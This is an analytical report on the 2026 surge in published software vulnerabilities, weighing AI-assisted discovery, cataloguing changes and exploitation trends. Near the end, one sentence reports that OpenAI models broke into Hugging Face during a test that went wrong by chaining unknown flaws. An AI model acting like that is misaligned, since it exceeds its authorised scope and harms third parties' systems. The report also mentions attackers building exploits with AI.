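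Security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser show a jump that was hard to see in the total. Mozilla released 61 fixes in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. It attributes the jump to its work with Anthropic on Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic announced the model and the programme on 7 April. An analyst watching Firefox fixes could have seen the change in one month, with a documented cause, but Mozilla's extra 103 entries made up only half of one per cent of the whole catalogue. The catalogue also recorded only part of Mozilla's work, with 176 CVEs from January to April compared with 560 fixes from February to April.

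In June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) mixes the two baselines by setting the 46.3 per cent overshoot beside the February median of 59,427. A count running 46 per cent above that median would reach about 87,000 for the year, but the new forecast was only 11 per cent above it.

The explanation for the rise also changed between May and June. In May, Gamblin described it as a cataloguing expansion in which AI played a minor part. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of the June update, lists AI-assisted discovery first among the causes, followed by issuers clearing their backlogs. Both explanations used counts up to the end of April, so the new emphasis came from evidence outside the series, such as Mozilla's fixes.

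In mid-2026, people still disagreed about whether the trend had changed. Cisco Talos (2026) put the count for the first half of the year 49 per cent above the same period in 2025, but its author was still waiting for a sharp change in the trend. The insurer Beazley's security arm thought that change had already happened. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports that disclosures had historically moved by no more than 10 per cent from one quarter to the next, then rose by 18.5 per cent in the first quarter and 36 per cent in the second. By the end of June, the series had probably departed from its earlier trend, and growth of 49 per cent was well above every reasonable baseline in the table.

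### The surge after June

By July, the count had undoubtedly changed. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the monthly totals from Google's threat-intelligence group as 5,045 in January, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Gamblin's revised model, fitted in May to data through the end of April, had forecast 5,761 for July.

Those figures come from different counts. For January, Gamblin has 4,283 CVEs and Google has 5,045, which is 18 per cent more. Joining Gamblin's spring figures to Google's summer figures would add a false step of about that size. But scaling July down by 18 per cent still leaves it 54 per cent above the forecast. With monthly noise of 15 per cent, the earlier waiting-time formula gives about half a month to detect a step that large, so July alone was enough to detect it.

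Microsoft's monthly security release grew even faster. Hinton reports Cisco Talos's estimate that it covered an average of about 100 flaws before June. It covered 206 in June and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), and Talos counted 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

Forecasters kept underestimating the rise. Greig (2026, *Google*) reported at the end of September that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted more than 67,000 CVEs for the year and that experts expected 96,000 by its end. Cornelißen (2026, *100.000 CVEs*) reports that VulnCheck's count stood at 100,222 on 13 November and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

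| Date | Count so far | Forecast for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | – | 59,427 |
| 5 May | 20,293 (to the end of April) | 65,632 |
| 18 June | – | about 66,000 |
| Late September | more than 67,000 | 96,000 |
| Mid-November | 97,664 or 100,222 | – |

Both November totals were still inside February's interval, whose upper end was 117,673. An analyst using that interval as an alarm threshold would have raised no alarm by mid-November, although the monthly count had doubled by July. FIRST was right to be so uncertain in February about the whole year, but an interval that wide can't detect a doubling.

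The final total may fall outside the interval anyway. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) gives 45,207 entries in the US database by 27 July. If CVE.ICU's figure is comparable, the catalogue grew by about 480 entries a day from then until mid-November, or 14,500 a month. At that pace it would pass 117,673 a few days before the end of December, though issuers publish little over the holidays.

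### The April changes at the US database

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, NIST changed how its National Vulnerability Database handles entries. The database still lists every CVE, so its total is unaffected. But NIST now adds details such as affected products only to entries that meet its priority criteria. It has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that the CVE's issuer has already scored. NIST moved entries from before March that were still waiting for analysis into a "Not Scheduled" category.

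Any series that relies on those details therefore has a reporting change in the same month as the most obvious date to test for an AI effect. For example, the count of flaws that NIST itself scored as critical could fall after April while the true number of critical flaws rose. An analyst who ran an interrupted time series dated to Mythos Preview would then attribute the fall to the model.

Older figures may have a milder version of the problem. Trend Micro cites an analysis in which the critical share of CVEs fell from about 13 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent in 2025. NIST has had a large backlog of unanalysed entries since early 2024. If the analysis counted unscored entries in the denominator, some of that fall is due to missing scores.

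The research institute Epoch AI (2026) avoided much of this by counting only flaws published by a fixed panel of 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The panel includes GitHub for flaws in its own products but excludes VulnCheck. It published about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity in June and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was about 490.

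The panel is close to being a control, which the total lacks, because neither GitHub's backfilling nor VulnCheck's expansion can affect it. Between January and July, the panel's monthly count of severe flaws rose by at least 2,000, while Google's monthly count of all CVEs rose by 5,400, so severe flaws from these 21 organisations account for more than a third of the increase.

Epoch AI warns that issuers revise severity ratings after publication. Its earlier figure for the record month was about 440, so revisions have since added 11 per cent. If the summer months receive similar revisions, the rise is a little larger than it looks. The panel doesn't rule out a change in the companies' own habits, such as publishing flaws they used to fix quietly.

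### How much of the surge AI explains

Google and Cisco Talos both attribute much of the surge to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast researchers find flaws and which types they find. Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI-discovered allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. The share among other flaws was 26 per cent.

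This is good evidence that AI-discovered flaws differ from others, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Google says the difference probably arises because researchers point their AI agents mostly at critical infrastructure. Google rated 58 per cent of the likely AI finds medium-risk and 39 per cent low-risk, against 28 and 69 per cent of the rest. The AI finds were therefore more often medium-risk, but the share rated above medium was about 3 per cent in both groups.

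According to Hinton, Talos says frontier models, including Mythos, have found familiar types of error in decades-old code, but no new type. Talos therefore expects the surge to peak and fade once the models have worked through that code. The precedent is the format-string flaw, a class of programming error that emerged in 2000. Discoveries of it climbed until 2005 and then declined.

If Talos is right, AI is working through a backlog of old flaws, and the rise is almost no evidence of how fast programmers create new ones. An analyst could test this by checking when programmers wrote the faulty code behind a random sample of the year's entries. If the explanation holds, monthly finds should also fall first at the companies that began searching with AI earliest. Mozilla should be among the first, and a continued climb there through 2027 would count against Talos's explanation.

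Labels on individual flaws suggest a much smaller role for AI. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, about 3 per cent of the total. The number of CVEs in that period rose 49 per cent from a year earlier, or by roughly 11,500, so the labelled flaws could explain at most 9 per cent of the rise. By 9 November VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's entries.

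These credits surely miss many vulnerabilities found with AI, because researchers don't have to say which tools they used. Google also says that public data undercounts AI finds. If AI explained the whole first-half rise, the credits would have caught about one AI find in eleven. That is plausible, but GitHub's backfilling was a large, documented cause of the rise in those months, so AI doesn't need to explain all of it.

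Epoch AI notes Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing alone has identified more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities. The 442 credited CVEs make up less than 5% of those. Many of the rest may be waiting for a fix or may have entered the catalogue without a credit. If many are still waiting, the count does not yet reflect AI's full effect.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register, as Cornelißen reports, that AI-driven searching is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". His opinion is informed, since VulnCheck handles the data every day, but the company also sells vulnerability intelligence and is one of the issuers that raised the count. No published breakdown supports his claim of a majority.

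An "AI-related" CVE usually means a flaw in AI software, regardless of who found it. Talos's keyword search found 452 of these in the first half of the year. Adding the keyword "openclaw" brought in 536 more, and the author wondered whether to keep publishing the figure. Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI software disclosed in 2026, about half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents. AI therefore also adds to the catalogue because AI software has flaws of its own, but these make up only a few per cent of the entries.

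Other explanations for the summer surge remain possible:

- More people may be looking for flaws, with or without good AI tools, because the subject has attracted so much attention. Epoch AI thinks this may explain part of its spike.
- A few vendors supplied many of the year's entries. Google names Oracle and the router maker Totolink.
- Some researchers have stopped giving vendors the customary 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing. If a quarter of all finders switched from 90 days to none, and each month brought 4,000 finds, the catalogue would gain about 3,000 extra entries once, without a single additional find.

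None of these seems large enough to explain two consecutive monthly totals above 10,000 and a still higher pace in the autumn. The timing fits AI better. If vendors take up to three months to fix what a model finds, flaws found from April onwards should reach the catalogue mostly between May and July, and Microsoft's and the panel's figures climbed steeply in June and July. Microsoft also announced MDASH, its own AI system for finding flaws, in May. This match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the surge was already known. Still, the timing, the documented use of AI at several vendors and the fixed panel together make AI-assisted discovery the most likely main cause of the rise after June. The evidence favours cataloguing as the explanation for the rise before May.

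### Flaws found and flaws used

Software flaws cause harm only when attackers use them, so a longer catalogue is not harmful in itself and may reflect good work by defenders. The KEV list, which records flaws used in real attacks, has grown more slowly than the catalogue. Talos found KEV additions in line with 2025 in the first quarter and up 13 per cent at mid-year. By October they were up 37 per cent from a year earlier, while CVEs were up 105 per cent.

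Talos interprets this as a sign that finding a flaw is different from attacking with it, and the Microsoft figures are consistent with that. Attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in September's release and one of the 1,415 in October's. But those counts date from soon after each release, when attackers had had little time to use the flaws. The KEV additions, which set off the earlier alarm chart, averaged nearly twice their 2025 level from August to November, so the gap between flaws found and flaws used had narrowed by the autumn.

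Other lists of exploited flaws show a larger rise.

| Who keeps the list | Comparison | Change in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | October 2026 with a year earlier | +37% |
| Google | Monthly average, January to August 2026 with all of 2025 | +67% |
| VulnCheck | Monthly average, July to mid-November 2026 with January to June | more than double |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month, and 127 in all of 2025, or 10.6 a month. The gap between the monthly rates is four standard errors if the counts varied only by chance, and 2.3 if their variance was three times the mean, so the rise is probably real. In its report on 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its numbers cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as people discover past incidents. The 2025 count has had longer to grow, so the comparison, if anything,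 understates the rise.

VulnCheck's figures are the easiest to misread. It found that attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws, and CyberScoop's headline reported that the threat level hasn't changed. With only 14 cases, the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent, so AI-discovered flaws could be anywhere from about half as likely to about one and a half times as likely to be exploited as flaws in general. Even if the share is steady, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total number of flaws doubles. VulnCheck had listed 495 exploited flaws by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November, still about 1.4 per cent of all CVEs, so the monthly number rose from about 83 in the first half of the year to about 190 after June.

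Part of that growth may again come from more cataloguing, because an exploited flaw without a CVE number is easy to leave off a list. Content management systems such as WordPress made up nearly a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck listed in the first half of the year. When issuers assign CVE numbers to more flaws in obscure add-ons, lists can start to include flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

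All these lists count distinct flaws, not attacks or victims. A gang that breaks into 1,000 companies through one flaw adds fewer entries than ten gangs that each break into one company through a different flaw. More than a third of the actively exploited flaws in Talos's October analysis dated from 2025 or earlier, so attackers still exploit many old ones.

### Whether attackers' use of AI explains the rise in exploitation

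Google splits exploited flaws into zero-days, which attackers use before the vendor has released a fix, and n-days, which they use after the fix is public. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and much of the increase came from August, which had 22. N-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch repaired and attack those who haven't installed it.

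They call this only a possibility, and the figures also fit a more ordinary explanation. Vendors released far more patches in 2026, so attackers had far more n-days (already disclosed flaws) to choose from, whether or not they used AI to study them. The BeyondTrust case that Google cites shows how this can happen. An AI research agent, Hacktron AI, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Nothing published about the case shows that the attackers themselves used AI. Google regards confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

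Faster exploitation would be better evidence of AI-assisted attacks, and two companies report it. VulnCheck reports that the typical time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, who reports a fall from 72 hours to 24. These figures are so far apart that they must measure different sets of flaws, and both are exposed to a bias that arises whenever the catalogue grows quickly.

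Suppose attackers exploit ten of each month's new flaws immediately and ten more six months later. In a steady year the average delay is three months. If the number of new flaws then doubles, attackers exploit 20 new flaws and ten old ones each month for the next six months, and the average delay falls to two months. This is a drop of a third, the same as in VulnCheck's figures, although no attacker has become faster. Growth of 49 per cent, as in the first half of 2026, would cut the average delay by a fifth. An analyst can avoid this bias by following the flaws published in each month separately and comparing the share exploited within, say, 30 days.

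There is direct evidence that some attackers use AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Google may have stopped the exploit before it was used in a large attack. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions. AI models are clearly capable of such attacks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test that went wrong, by chaining at least three unknown flaws.

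These cases show that AI-assisted attacks happen, but they don't show what share of the extra exploited flaws involved AI. Google's count rose by about seven a month, so a handful of AI-assisted exploits each month would make up most of the rise, while one or two would make up a small part of it.

CISA's new nomination form and patching rules can't explain the whole rise, because Google's and VulnCheck's lists don't depend on them and both rose. In early December, an analyst could have said only that attackers were exploiting more distinct flaws than in 2025, that the much larger supply of published flaws probably explained part of the rise, and that attackers' use of AI explained an unknown part.

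Investigators could narrow that unknown part by examining every exploited flaw on CISA's list from a single quarter, since there are perhaps only 100. For each flaw, they could record whether a person or an AI tool found it and whether the attackers left any trace of AI in their code or on their servers.
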